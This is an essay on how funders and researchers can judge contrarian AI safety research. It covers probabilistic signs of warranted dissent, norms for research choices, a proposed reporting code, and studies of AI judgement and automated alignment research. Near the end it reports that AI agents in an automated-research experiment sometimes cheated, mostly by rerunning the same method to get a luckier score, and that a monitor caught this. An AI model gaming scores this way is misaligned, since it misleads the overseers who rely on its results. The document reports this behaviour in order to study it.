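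A careful claim such as "three of four designs missed most rare concepts in artificial data" gets less attention than a sweeping one such as "sparse autoencoders are dead". Authors who want both attention and a reputation for care can put the sweeping claim in the title and the caveats deep in the paper, so it is worth comparing the title, the abstract and any social media posts with the results. A mismatch isn't proof of attention-seeking, though, because an editor may have written the headline, and beginners often exaggerate out of excitement.

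### How much two signs are worth

A sign is evidence only to the extent that warranted dissenters show it more often than unwarranted ones. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that of 1,000 dissenters, 200 are warranted and 800 are not, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. A dated prediction comes from 80% of the warranted dissenters and 20% of the others, which makes it four times likelier when the dissent is warranted. A fair comparison with a strong baseline comes from 50% and 10%, so it is five times likelier. If the two signs are independent within each group, the odds after seeing both are

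(1/4) × 4 × 5 = 5

or 5 to 1 that the dissent is warranted. In numbers of people, 80 warranted dissenters show both signs, and so do 16 of the others.

The two signs are probably not independent, because someone who has learned what funders like may display both to please them. In the table, the number of warranted dissenters with both signs stays at 80, while the number of others with both varies.

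| Unwarranted dissenters with both signs | Odds that the dissent is warranted | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (independent) | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 40 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 80 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the last row, every unwarranted dissenter who ran a fair comparison also made a prediction, so the odds are no better after seeing both signs than after seeing the prediction alone.

A missing sign counts against a dissenter only if a warranted dissenter would probably have shown it. With these numbers, the odds that the dissent is warranted fall from 1:4 to 1:16 if there is no dated prediction. They fall only to about 1:7 if there is no fair comparison, because half of the warranted dissenters lack one too. In a branch of theory where nobody can run such a comparison, its absence leaves the odds at 1:4.

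The signs also become less useful once people know that funders reward them. If 60% of unwarranted dissenters start making predictions with specific dates, warranted dissenters are only 1.3 times as likely to make them. Funders should therefore rely most on signs that someone other than the dissenter has checked. They need less evidence to fund a small pilot, which can be worth its cost even when the idea will probably fail.

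### Norms for criticising research choices

Someone can argue honestly and carefully for research that nobody should do. In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) propose a way to criticise researchers' choice of what to study. They treat research as a practice of asking and answering questions, with norms that researchers can break.

Fischer divides these norms into obligations and prohibitions. An obligation applies when a question has a feature that makes it important to answer, so some of the scientists capable of pursuing it should do so. During a pandemic, for instance, some of the people able to research vaccines should research them. A prohibition applies when a question has a "bug", such as requiring needless animal suffering, so no scientist should pursue it.

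In disputes over AI safety, it helps to distinguish the claim that some researchers should study a problem from the claim that no researcher should. Suppose nobody with access to a company's models is studying whether they behave well only during tests. A contrarian can say that the field has failed in an obligation without accusing any particular interpretability researcher of choosing badly. Someone who claims that a line of research is too dangerous to pursue is criticising everyone who works on it, and so needs a stronger argument.

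Other considerations can override either kind of norm, and Fischer thinks this is the difficulty. Broad norms leave most choices open, since there are many ways to help in a pandemic. Specific norms conflict, for example when the only way to develop a vaccine harms animals, and people then need a further rule for weighing them. Fischer also prefers to consider the cost of acquiring the skills a question requires instead of whether scientists already have them, because sometimes none do, which is common for contrarian directions.

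### A proposed code for AI safety research

Navaie proposes a more detailed code for how AI safety researchers document and check their claims. Its eight principles include full reporting of failed experiments, claims in proportion to the evidence, and independent verification. Readers score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, based on what they can confirm from the paper and its published materials.

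The code requires more evidence when more depends on a claim. Researchers doing early conceptual work need only label their conjectures, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Empirical claims used to steer research agendas also need an analysis plan, complete results and the materials for a replication. If researchers say a method reduces the risk of catastrophe, an outside team should have tried to replicate or break it. The full code applies when someone uses a claim to justify releasing a system.

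This arrangement is fair to contrarians, though it may be stricter than some of them expect. A new theory of agents belongs in the lightest category. But if its author also presents experiments to show that interpretability has stalled and that people should leave it, those experiments must meet a higher standard of evidence because they are meant to steer research agendas. Contrarians often ask readers to judge this kind of criticism as leniently as the new theory.

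Navaie also describes a procedure for researchers who say their results are too dangerous to publish. The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert decide together what to withhold. They sign a public record of the kinds of material withheld and set a date or condition for reconsidering. They can also share the material privately with people who will try to replicate it. Under this procedure, MIRI could have kept its optimisation research secret while giving a few outsiders enough information to judge it.

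To discourage faking, the code includes random audits and a lottery that selects some papers for independent verification. In a trial on eight alignment papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), which shows that people can apply the rules consistently. The trial didn't test whether papers with high scores are more often right, which would require following their claims for several years.

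### Applying the signs to established work

None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited independent verification, though all came from well-populated areas. Four were about training on human feedback, three about red-teaming or safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. Only one met the pilot's standard for complete reporting. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but these were the red-teaming and robustness papers, which are about such tests. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a contrarian whose results nobody has replicated is in much the same position as other researchers.

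Established researchers also tend to lack stopping conditions. A team that trains models on feedback rarely says what result would make it give up the approach, and a company with a successful product has little reason to ask. A funder could require dated predictions from both contrarian and established researchers before renewing their grants. The first sign also applies to critics of contrarian work, so people who dismiss agent foundations should be able to describe it in terms its supporters accept.

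The established approach deserves better starting odds if it has a long record of useful results. A funder can judge training on feedback partly by how today's models behave, so they need indirect signs less. But that record covers only the conditions in which people have used the method. Its defenders are making a forecast when they say it will also work on systems far more capable than people, and the same indirect signs are useful for judging that forecast.

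### How well people judge proposals in advance

Funders have to judge most proposals before there are any results, and it is unclear how good anyone is at this. Jamie Shaw relies on studies that found review scores had some accuracy in the short term and none in the long term. Those studies measured success by things like citations and influence on policy, which a method can achieve without making AI safer.

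When such studies follow only funded proposals, they can also make reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later success across all proposals, and a funder supports the top-scoring 10%. Among those, the correlation is only about 0.23, because their scores are all similarly high. Reviewers could be fairly good at rejecting hopeless proposals and still be poor at ranking the best ones. A funder could test this by also funding a few rejected proposals chosen at random.

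In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models predict which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores.

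Researchers from outside that person's discussion agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, which is still consistent with guessing because there were only 92 pairs.

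The 77% figure covers unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion and 49% afterwards, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose only for judgements in which researchers were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and these were less than a fifth of the total. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so a more thorough review might do better.

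Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with other researchers and can't show whether they were right. That makes it a poor guide to judging dissent, because a model would lose points for preferring a good contrarian proposal that most researchers wrongly disliked. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar weakness. It scores AI-written proposals by how closely they match what research communities published the following year, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

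AI models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. AI judgement currently helps least with choosing which question to ask, which is usually what a contrarian's main claim is about.

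### When testing costs less than arguing

If people judge proposals poorly, it may be better to test more of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed how easy this has become for some problems. They gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a model for about half an hour and receive a score.

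Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from each attempt while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts for each problem, so luck probably inflated it. Luck can't explain the whole result, because the top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also outperformed the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues treat the results mainly as evidence that agents can find promising methods at a scale people can't match.

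At $4 an hour for each agent, five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, or about $6 per method, plus graphics processors. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so an hour's argument between two of them about one method would cost $300, more than the agent time needed to test dozens of methods. For problems like these, a funder has little reason to reject an idea because it sounds implausible.

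When testing takes few resources, the signs also carry different weight. Suppose 95% of warranted dissenters and 60% of the others now run a strong baseline. Running one is then only 1.6 times as likely when the dissent is warranted, down from five times in the earlier example. Failing to run one becomes much more suspicious, since it is eight times as likely when the dissent is unwarranted.

Trying many methods also makes it easier to mislead people with a lucky result. If a useless method has a 1% chance of looking good in one test, someone who tries 150 of them has a 78% chance of at least one apparent success, so it becomes more important to ask how many methods a dissenter tried. The agents in the experiment had to describe each method before seeing its score, but they still sometimes cheated. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full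 paper on the experiment, reports that a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score.

Even when ideas were easy to test, the agents kept to familiar ones. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. These methods did at least as well on the main scores, but in open-ended audits, the novel method was much better than the usual one at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. A field that automates its research may therefore still need someone to insist on unusual directions.

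All these problems already had tests that gave a score. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such questions could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, which would leave everyone confident in a method that doesn't work.

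Researchers can therefore test claims such as "this training method reduces sycophancy in small models" instead of arguing about them. A contrarian who says the test measures the wrong thing, or that the method will fail on far more capable systems, still has to persuade people largely by argument. The automated experiments provide only a little evidence on the second point. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.
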